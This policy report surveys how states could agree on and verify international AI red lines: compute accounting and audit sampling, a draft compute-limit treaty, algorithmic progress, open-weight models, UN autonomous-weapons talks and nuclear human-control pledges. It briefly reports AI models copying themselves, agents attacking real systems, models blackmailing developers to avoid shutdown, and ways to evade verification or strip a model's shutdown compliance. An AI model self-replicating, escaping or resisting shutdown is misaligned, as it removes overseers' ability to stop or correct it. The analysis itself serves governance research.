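Inspectors could also check an operator's records by repeating some of the work. The operator would declare every computing job and save the code, the data and snapshots of the model along the way. Inspectors would choose parts of these jobs at random, rerun them from the saved snapshots on computers both sides trust, and see whether the results match.

Inspectors may need to check only a small sample of a company's log to catch a hidden run. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 290 days, or 29 million chip-days, and hides a run of 10²⁶ operations among its ordinary jobs. The hidden run takes up a tenth of the total, so the company must falsify a tenth of its log. If inspectors re-run *n* random stretches of equal length and always recognise a false one, their chance of catching the company is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which exceeds 99% at 44 stretches. If the hidden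 run were a tenth of the size, they would need to check 459.

Instead of making false entries, the company could claim that some of its chips were idle or slow. Power meters would help expose this, because a busy chip uses more electricity than an idle one. Inspectors would estimate how much computing the site could have done with the power it used, then check whether the declared jobs accounted for all of it. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. A violation would be impossible if it required more chip-hours than remained unexplained.

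A cleverer way to cheat would be to write code and data that pass a partial re-run while doing something else. Rounding can also make identical jobs give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors must tolerate small mismatches, which a cheater might exploit. Re-running also puts the most secrets at risk, since inspectors need the code, the data and the weights. It would have to be done in a data centre that both governments were confident could not leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Researchers have developed parts of the method, but Baker and colleagues still list trusted clusters and tests for deceptive code among the problems to solve.

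### Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers

The remaining methods depend on people and are available now. Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and break into networks without the other state's consent. They may find an unregistered site. But an agency rarely reveals its sources and methods, so other governments cannot check its claims, and an accused state can dismiss them as lies. Spying on a treaty partner can also damage the trust the treaty was meant to build.

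Interviews may expose inconsistencies between employees' accounts and company records, but a well-prepared liar can defeat them. Better lie detectors might help, though Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse the technology. Whistleblower programmes are easy to set up, and a narrow, confidential channel need not expose trade secrets. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 500 people know, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is a more than 99% chance that somebody will. With 50 people, the chance is about 40%. The real odds could be much lower in a state that threatens informants' families, because people's decisions would not be independent if the same fear deterred them all.

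Automation may make whistleblowing a weaker check on compliance. A secret project that would once have needed hundreds of engineers could use AI agents for much of the work, leaving fewer people who could report it.

Witnesses matter most for verifying a ban on research, because research may leave no trace in a data centre. The draft treaty would have states interview AI researchers and run whistleblower programmes to make sure nobody is working on forbidden methods. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that a government could use such a system to watch scientists for other reasons, and that published work on verification may teach people how to evade it.

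Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways, using chip features, network taps and power sensors alongside intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six at once. But this conclusion applies to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and they expect that, until much more research is done, a determined state would get around the technical checks.

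### A treaty built on compute limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods, published the draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would forbid states to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could test a system against that definition safely. The practical rules therefore limit the computing power that goes into training:

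- No one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need advance written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would see the code and data and allow only methods on an approved list.
- No one may spend more than 10²³ operations on further training of a model that already exists.
- Clusters more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in declared and monitored sites.

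A state that broke the limits without authorisation would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so its accusers would not have to prove its intent. The treaty would also ban research into better general-purpose training methods, training across scattered sites and faster AI chips.

The draft agreement treats limits on what AI systems can do as preferable, but it limits compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. It also aims to prevent dangerous models from being created, because once one exists, states have to control everyone who runs it, which requires much more invasive checks.

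The choice of training limit is largely a guess, as the drafters acknowledge. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training above a fixed limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A limit of 10²⁷ would be comparatively easy to verify, because breaking it takes about 29 million chip-days, but it would allow much more powerful models. Lowering the limit to 10²⁴ would leave a wide safety margin, but a violator could exceed it in a month with 1,000 chips in an ordinary building, so verification would depend on the chip register being almost complete.

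Compute is also a poor proxy for independent action. The treaty would let people keep running existing models, and three open-weight models had already copied themselves in Air and colleagues' tests. The compute limits would not stop one of these models from spreading or require its owner to have a working off switch. The limits could slow the arrival of systems that would be harder to stop, which may be enough for someone who mainly fears superintelligence. A government that wants to prohibit unauthorised copying or break-ins would need other rules as well.

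### Faster algorithms

The draft treaty estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates, from about 2.8 to 4. At a factor of three, a capability that takes 100,000 chips and 29 days would need only 10,000 chips after just over two years and 1,000 after just over four, when it would also fall below the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. To keep the same protection, states would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about two chips within two years, and inspectors would soon have to search private homes. The drafters propose a ban on research to prevent this, though they dislike restricting science.

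Recent evidence suggests that AI progress may be speeding up. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

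Algorithms may not be improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company uses more chips or better data, and a compute limit would restrain the use of more chips. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member's view that efficiency gains account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, the 100,000-chip job would need 10,000 chips after one year and 1,000 after two.

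There are two reasons for caution about the data. First, in the forum discussion *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. The steep fall would then reflect a company catching up. Second, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of a METR research note, reports that two broad measures of capability show no such break in trend. The note suggests this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output. Even if gw is right, a fixed limit would be vulnerable to such jumps, because two years of improvements at the usual rate, applied at once, would cut the compute that a capability requires to a ninth.

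Pachocki proposes basing common safety limits on loss itself. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. Such a limit would account for better algorithms, which a compute limit does not. But Kaplan (2026), writing on behalf of Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The draft treaty's limits do cover reinforcement learning, because they count operations in every kind of training.

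Loss would also be harder for a rival to verify. Outsiders can estimate how many operations a country can perform by counting its chips. To measure loss, they would need to run the developer's unfinished model on text that was not in its training data, which would require access to one of the company's most valuable files. Mowshowitz adds that scores are hard to compare between companies, partly because their models divide text into different units. Loss may work as a voluntary measure among companies that share data, but chips are the better basis for an agreement between governments that expect each other to cheat.

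### Downloadable models

By December 2026, the best downloadable models were only months behind the best closed ones. If a treaty tried to keep an ability inside monitored data centres, anyone could therefore soon get it from a downloadable model, unless states also stopped developers from publishing model weights. States could check compliance with a publication ban fairly easily, because anyone can see a public file, but the ban would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

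In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall these models, so the draft treaty would let people go on using them and would limit only further training, to 10²³ operations. Its drafters consider this limit enforceable. But 10²³ operations take about 2,900 chip-days, so a hundred chips in a shipping container could reach the limit in 29 days. Inspectors would be unlikely to find the container, so they would again depend on having tracked the chips.

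Further training can also change what a model tends to do. Someone could remove a downloaded model's tendency to avoid copying itself, or train it to ignore requests to stop, with far less computing power than the original developer used. The treaty leaves training below 10²² operations unmonitored, and sixteen H100s can perform that many operations in about 18 days.

Closed models are easier to check than published ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights in a very secure, closely monitored data centre, because inspectors can check how people use a model only if they know about every running copy. No government knows how many copies of a published model exist. Cloud companies could check their customers' identities and watch for suspicious activity, which would make it harder for an escaped copy to rent machines, but these checks would not cover someone who runs a copy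 on sixteen chips of their own.

### What rivals could verify

Rivals could most easily verify that people can stop the systems in a declared data centre. Inspectors would test the site's off switch and check the machines that stopped against the register. They would need access but no new technology, and they would learn relatively little about the models. The immediate obstacle is political, as President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety in October 2026 (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Days earlier he had signed a voluntary accord with American AI companies that includes independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026), but domestic audits give a rival no right to check anything.

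Verifying whether a system exceeded its authority will take longer. Inspectors would need trustworthy records of what the system did, which depend on the hardware and re-running methods that researchers are still developing. Inspectors would also need to know what the system's owner had permitted, because a government whose agent had opened an unauthorised account could claim afterwards that someone had approved it. Owners could prevent such disputes by depositing a sealed, dated fingerprint of each agent's permissions before it started work. When an agent breaks into a computer abroad, the victim's logs are already good evidence of the intrusion, although it may be hard to prove which country's agent was responsible.

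States may never be able to verify that no AI system is running beyond human control anywhere in the world. One copy on sixteen chips is too small for satellites to detect, and it may be using unregistered hardware or a model that anyone can download, so failing to find such a copy would prove very little. At most, a treaty could require each state to report and switch off any uncontrolled copy found on its territory, and to let inspectors confirm that the machines running it had stopped.

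## What have talks on autonomous weapons and nuclear command achieved?

Governments have been discussing weapons that choose their own targets, one kind of machine independence, since 2014. No diplomatic process has considered a rule on machine independence for longer. By the end of 2026, the talks had produced a definition that the United States, Russia and China could all accept, but no binding rule and no agreement to negotiate one.

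An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to meet informally, did so in each of the next three years, and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Despite its name, the group is open to every party, and its members speak for their governments.

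Progress was slow. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described the decisions of the 2021 review conference as "missed opportunities". In October 2023 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026. A month later the parties asked the group only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Those elements could become part of a treaty or a voluntary declaration, or go unused. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a ban, complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that the group was still "far from negotiating an actual outcome".

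### What counts as human control

Much of the argument has been about the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organisation Article 36 put forward in 2013 and the ICRC still uses. It means roughly that a person must understand, direct and answer for what a weapon does. Hardly any government openly defends weapons without human control. They disagree about when people must exercise it, for example whether a commander must approve each strike or only decide where and when to launch the weapon.

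The United States has preferred a phrase from Pentagon policy, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which lets the amount of control vary with the weapon and the situation. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), a working draft, used a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Varella's *Make It or Break It* (2025) reported that delegates had been debating the meaning of a nearly identical phrase three months earlier.

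By September 2026 the wording had become "control and human judgment", in which "human" no longer clearly describes the control. A United Nations transcript records that Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text specifies elsewhere that humans exercise the control. Governments had agreed that control was necessary, but not on how much of it a weapon needs. Turkey stated that the phrase does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, and Russia maintained that each state should choose its own methods.

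The December draft was more useful where it listed specific control measures. It said states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out alone, and make sure that people can deactivate it in time. They should also make sure that it cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission. A court could check most of these measures more easily than it could decide whether control was "meaningful". But the draft used "should" rather than "must", so it only advised states to take them.

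### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

The draft would have banned weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulated the others. The bans covered inherently indiscriminate weapons, the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and any other weapon incapable of complying with international humanitarian law, which governs how states fight wars. That law already forbids such weapons, so the bans would mostly have restated it.

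The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions that would have gone further. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects that police forces, armed groups or criminals might acquire such weapons.

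The second addition would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects are legitimate targets only while an army is using them. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be carrying families again by the time a drone reaches it.

Both additions would be red lines in the strict sense, because no safeguard would make an exception acceptable. But the text had become weaker by the time the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, records Brazil's regret that the report no longer required weapons to be reliable and predictable, or their use to be traceable, and that its language on prohibitions was weaker too. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for fundamental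 changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless considered the report a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

The main achievement was a definition of autonomous weapons. It covers any combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by its operator, resulting in loss of life. According to a United Nations transcript, before the group adopted the definition, its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, recorded the group's understanding that it applies based on what a system is capable of doing, regardless of its purpose or primary function. A drone with an autonomous mode therefore counts even if a pilot is steering it.

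This makes the definition very broad. The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the parts of a system to be functionally integrated, while the final one requires only that they operate together. In a military network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire. Read literally, the definition might make each sensor part of an autonomous weapon, and nobody could list the parts in advance. This breadth does little harm as long as the definition is only a description, but it would matter much more if a ban depended on it.

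### A test case: the strike in Zaporizhzhia

In July 2026 a Russian drone struck Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. People reportedly chose the area, and AI on board the drone chose the object to hit. Many military uses of autonomy probably divide control this way, with a person deciding to attack and software choosing the exact target.

The table applies six standards to the strike, assuming the report is accurate. One comes from China's working papers of 2018 and 2022, which describe an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations.

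| Standard | Does it cover the drone? | Would it forbid the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of December 2025 | Yes, because a person who sets the target parameters does not exempt the system | Only if it broke humanitarian law, for example because nobody could anticipate and limit its effects |
| Group's definition, September 2026 | Yes, if the software chose among the objects in the area | No, because a definition forbids nothing |
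| ICRC proposals, August 2026 | Yes | Yes, if the software was looking for people or for objects that are not military by nature |
| China's description | Almost certainly not, because people chose the area | No |
| Meaningful human control | Yes | It depends on whether the people who launched the drone understood what it might attack |
| Red line on independent action | Only if the drone exceeded its instructions or nobody could stop it | The same |

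The chair's explanation makes the second row fairly clear. If personnel pick out a particular formation of vehicles and the drone only finds it, they have chosen a "specific group of targets". If they give the drone a class of objects, such as vehicles in a certain district, and it decides which to attack, the definition covers the drone. Giving it only a map reference looks much more like giving it a class of objects.

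The disagreement between the ICRC's proposals and China's description matters more than the small differences between drafts. A weapon that met all five of China's criteria would be useless to an army, which needs weapons that stop when ordered and avoid its own troops. A ban limited to such weapons would require a military power to give up very little and would not affect the drones armies already use.

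Most of these standards would require evidence that is hard to get. A captured drone's software could show that the drone was able to choose targets, which is all the September definition requires. Proving that the software, and not a remote pilot, chose a particular target would require records that the attacker probably holds. A traceability requirement, whose absence from the final text Brazil regretted, might have helped.

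### What the military powers wanted

After adopting the report, the parties had to decide what to do with it. The table lists positions that governments took in September 2026.

| State | What it wanted next | Its reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | More discussion and no new restrictions | Humanitarian law already applies in full, and autonomous weapons can reduce the harm that war does |
| United States | Several more years of expert work, with voluntary exchanges about national practice | Experts still have to clarify how existing rules apply and when a state should review a modified weapon |
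| China | A mandate that every party could accept | It supports developing rules for new technology within the convention, but gave few details |
| India | Plenty of time for further deliberation | States face different threats, and rules should not stigmatise a technology or hinder legitimate research |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support | Progress depends on preserving the consensus and drawing on legal, military and technical expertise |
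| France | Preferably negotiations, but otherwise whatever could win consensus | The report is a solid basis, though experts still have to settle several points |
| Turkey | No step towards a binding treaty | New rules should not affect legitimate industry or force anyone to share proprietary technology |

Russia is right that humanitarian law applies to these weapons. Its opponents agree but doubt that the law is detailed enough, because states wrote most of it when people had to judge each target. No existing rule specifies, for example, how often software may mistake a tractor for a tank. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons could be more precise than soldiers, which may prove correct for some of them. But a government that believed this would have little reason to fear a requirement that such weapons be predictable and reliable.

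The American argument for more expert work is stronger, because the definition leaves difficult technical questions open. But the talks had already lasted twelve years, and new questions will keep arising as technology changes. Austria argued that another round of deliberation would not resolve the remaining disputes, and Mexico wanted to move straight to negotiation.

Singapore took a position between the two camps. It shared the hope for binding rules but thought a treaty would have little effect if the states with the most advanced weapons stayed out. This is the most serious objection to going ahead without those states.

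### The August appeal and the November conference

On 25 August 2026 Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal for binding rules. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes their warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". They asked states to use the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November to start negotiating a treaty.

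Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026) favours a treaty, but in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* he gives a detailed account of the text's progress through the rest of the week and who objected to which words. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states would have accepted a one-year deadline. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

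Under the consensus rule, however, any one of the 128 parties could block the proposal. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and during the night it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

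The parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. They will decide whether it should be binding only after the group finishes drafting. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough.

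The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had prevented an immediate treaty mandate. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, called the result an "empty agreement".

Thöni has a point, because the group must now draft an instrument, whereas before it only had to list elements of one. But the majority asked for a commitment to negotiate binding law and did not get it. Russia and the United States can also still veto every later step. If the consensus rule made a better result impossible, as the Swiss defence implies, another two years under it may well end the same way.

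Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, without the objectors. States did this with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, after CCW talks had produced only limited restrictions. The United States, Russia and China never joined the resulting ban. Løvold thinks states serious about the issue will now have to negotiate elsewhere. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate, but in September it warned against moving the talks because separate processes could deepen the divisions.

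### Human control of nuclear weapons

The United States and China have reached a narrower agreement on nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed, in the White House's words, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary included the same point. The two leaders also stressed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

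This was a political statement, without inspections or penalties, and it probably required neither country to change its plans. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. China's agreement was new, and it was significant because the two governments agreed on little else in arms control.

The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the analysis that informs it. Suppose an AI system analyses satellite data, concludes that missiles are on their way and recommends a response. A president with ten minutes to decide follows the recommendation without time to check the system's conclusion. Both countries would still have kept the commitment, because a human made the decision. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, whose job was to assess warnings, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. Replacing him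 with software would not breach the 2024 statement. The three Western powers made a broader promise in 2022, to keep human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, which would cover an officer in his position.

Reports after the US–China meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 described a wider understanding that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. If both governments mean it, this would extend the principle well beyond nuclear weapons. But governments could interpret "autonomous" and "major" very differently.

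The meaning of "autonomous" remains unsettled. After twelve years, the parties to the CCW have only a working definition of an autonomous weapon, and it concerns the choice of targets. An understanding about military actions might also cover AI that plans a campaign, directs other machines or attacks computer networks. If a general approves a plan that software wrote, two governments might disagree about whether the operation is autonomous.

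The word "major" is also unclear. The launch of an invasion would surely qualify, and a single drone strike like the one in Zaporizhzhia probably would not. It is much less clear whether a thousand such strikes in one night would count, since each would be minor but together they could amount to one of the largest attacks of a war. Missile defence is also a hard case, because shooting down a large salvo is a major action by most standards, but people may be too slow to approve each interception. Unless the two governments agree on what counts as major, neither could easily accuse the other of breaking the understanding.

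### Lessons for a general red line

The governments could not agree on any new ban, but they agreed on a fairly detailed definition, partly because it created no obligations. Turkey joined the September consensus only after stating for the record that the definition was descriptive and did not prejudge any future understanding. Negotiators working on a general red line might also find definitions the easiest place to start, but governments will probably reopen those definitions once a prohibition depends on them.

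The nuclear statement suggests that rivals can agree quickly to forbid something neither of them wants to do. Autonomous weapons, however, give armies an advantage because software reacts faster than people and keeps working when an enemy jams the radio link. Loss of control resembles the nuclear case in that no government wants an AI system that its own people cannot stop. But preventing it may require limits on research or foreign inspectors in data centres, which governments would resist for much the same reasons they resist limits on weapons.

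Singapore's objection would also apply more strongly to a general red line. A landmine ban can protect many people even if some powers refuse to join, because each member gives up its own mines. But a treaty on frontier models would achieve little without the few states that could host their developers.

The comparison is also limited because weapons rules cover decisions that commanders delegate, and loss of control involves actions that nobody delegated. The Zaporizhzhia drone may have done exactly what its users wanted, and critics object to its users leaving that choice to software. Better isolation from the internet, closer monitoring and a faster shutdown would have helped with the attack on Hugging Face, but a rule requiring a commander to approve each target would not have, because nobody delegated that attack.

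A few measures could serve both purposes. The December draft's provisions on deactivating a weapon in time and preventing it from changing its own mission would apply even if the weapon did something its commander never intended. But France listed limits on a weapon changing its own mission among the points missing from the September report, so the expert group will have to take them up again in 2027.

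## What have the UN and governments done with the proposal?

When campaigners brought the proposal for a general red line on AI to the UN in September 2025, it had no treaty body, mandate or timetable, unlike the talks on autonomous weapons, which have all three. Since then, UN officials have taken up much of the proposal's language, the United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and the EU has gained the power to fine companies that neglect the risk of losing control of their models. None of these steps prohibits AI from acting outside human control.

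### A campaign with a deadline

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley helped organise it. More than 90 organisations have signed, along with 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award in computer science. Individual signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's head of information security Jason Clinton, and several prominent Chinese computer scientists. Their signatures do not commit their employers. No state has signed, because the campaign invites only individuals and organisations.

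The appeal asks governments for red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, fifteen months after its launch. That is very fast for a treaty, but the landmine ban, one of the campaign's precedents, took about as long. Canada challenged other states in October 1996 to agree on a ban, and they signed one in December 1997. But the landmine campaigners had a government willing to lead the talks, and the AI campaign's mid-2026 account of its progress names no government in that role.

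The hurry was partly due to a forecast that AI systems might be able to replicate on their own as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. That forecast has held up fairly well. By early 2026, models in tests could copy themselves onto poorly protected machines.

The campaign held six workshops in five countries within six months. Attendees included representatives of the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark, but the campaign lists nobody from the American or Chinese government. It reports that the same six risks came up every time: help with making weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and harm to children.

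This convergence was probably less independent than the campaign claims, since the same organisers were involved throughout. The London meeting also produced a slightly different list of seven, which added critical infrastructure and human rights. People can agree that loss of control belongs on a list while disagreeing about what to forbid, as the five competing wordings show. Another expert workshop, at a conference in Paris in February 2026, concluded that enforceable red lines would still need agreed thresholds, ways to verify compliance, and a coalition of diplomats.

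### From Delhi to the General Assembly

The campaign suggested several routes to an agreement, starting with the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. It hoped states would endorse some initial red lines there by turning the promises companies had made in Seoul into shared thresholds for regulation and public procurement. In its later account of the summit, the campaign mentions a workshop it held during the event, but no such endorsement.

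Guterres said in Delhi that he aimed to make human control of AI "a technical reality", and that this required meaningful human oversight of every high-stakes decision (Arab News, *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI*, 2026). This standard suits decisions that people delegate to AI, such as whether to approve a loan or fire a missile. It fits independent action less well, because when an AI agent copies itself to a stranger's server, nobody has delegated that decision to it.

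The second route was the UN's new scientific panel. In Delhi, Guterres announced that the General Assembly had confirmed the panel's 40 members, including two signatories of the appeal, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The campaign wanted the panel to publish a brief on which red lines would be technically clear and verifiable. But the General Assembly had asked the panel for assessments that inform policy without prescribing it. The panel can therefore explain whether a test could detect replication, but governments have to decide whether to forbid it. Bengio, who co-chaired the panel, told the Security Council in September that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". To meet that goal, developers would have to prove that they have control, as the Beijing statement also requires.

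The panel's first report was due in time for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum that met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The campaign hoped the forum would consult widely and summarise red lines in an outcome document, but the forum was not designed to agree prohibitions. Guterres, in his *Secretary-General's remarks* at its launch in September 2025, had given it three goals: safe and trustworthy systems, compatible national rules, and open innovation.

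UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026) includes red lines among the priorities for states to discuss in Geneva, together with safety, transparency and help for countries that lack computing power. The account describes speeches, mostly about children, abusive deepfakes and unequal access, and mentions no agreed list of prohibitions. It also compares AI to a car, a tool that needs rules for "those behind the wheel". That comparison works for misuse but not for loss of control, because it depends on a person being in control.

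The campaign also wanted a group of willing countries to promote red lines in the G7, the G20 and BRICS. France, which holds the G7 presidency until 31 December, named AI safety as a priority in February, and one of the campaign's workshops took place at a G7-labelled conference in Paris. In its 2023 Hiroshima code of conduct, the G7 had already asked developers of the most advanced systems to consider the risk of models "making copies of themselves" when testing them. The code is voluntary and forbids nothing, but in adopting it seven governments, including the American one, accepted that replication deserved attention.

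As a last step, the campaign proposed that by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly pass a resolution inviting negotiations or ministers issue a joint statement launching them. Neither would need American consent, because no state has a veto in the General Assembly and willing ministers can sign a statement without the United States. American opposition would still make the result much less valuable. On 22 September, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

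The campaign says it has worked with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but in its mid-2026 account it named no state that had formally proposed a red line on independent action. Governments have since spoken about human control in general terms. Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council in September that the top priority was to "retain human judgment and control" over AI. Nearly every government could support that goal, which does not specify which systems would have to be switched off.

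### Türk's test

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made the clearest attempt by a UN official to define an unacceptable system. On 7 September 2026 he told the Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, and called for international red lines. He said an AI system is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* that both examples have precedents, though Türk did not name any system.

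The test is useful because it is based on conduct. Investigators can prove an escape from server logs, and the public can understand why it matters. The test is less useful for measuring how powerful a model is, because the result depends partly on how well the test environment is built. A fairly weak model can escape a badly built one, and a much stronger model may stay inside a good one.

The 2026 incidents show how much would depend on how escape is defined. OpenAI's agents escaped by any definition. Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models also attacked real systems, but they used a connection that someone had left open, so a company could argue that they never escaped. The part about blackmail is even harder to define. If blackmail in fictional scenarios counts, several leading models of 2025 were already too powerful, but if it doesn't, regulators would have to wait until a model blackmailed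 a real person.

In the remarks Stanciuc quotes, Türk also did not say what should happen to a system that fails. Retraining it, withdrawing it from sale and destroying its weights would be very different penalties. A rule that allowed retraining would be a threshold rather than a red line.

He addressed his call to the countries that host AI development and those in its supply chains. This is a sensible group, because it would include the Netherlands, the home of ASML. It would also include Taiwan, the home of TSMC, but Taiwan has no seat at the UN, which is a difficulty for any UN process.

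Türk complained that "a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI", named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and said his office would talk to the companies directly. He can investigate and advise but not make law, so his test has no legal force unless a government adopts it.

### The Security Council hears two sets of proposals

Two weeks later, on 23 September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Security Council for shared international rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again.

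Amodei cautiously starts with a ban on making biological weapons with AI. A treaty already forbids making these weapons, so governments would give up nothing by agreeing to the ban. A rule on AI acting independently would come later, if at all, because states would first need the means to verify it.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also argued at the session against rules that favour closed models. He told the Council that his team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, but the models' safeguards had blocked it, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. One of the campaign's example red lines, read literally, would prohibit every model whose copies nobody can recall, which would have ruled out that defence. Roytburg points out that the companies asking for extensive testing and verification are also among the few that could easily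 afford it.

Guterres made his own proposals to the Council on 24 November. He asked states to agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He also wanted them to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said companies should answer for their systems, as makers of aircraft and medicines do.

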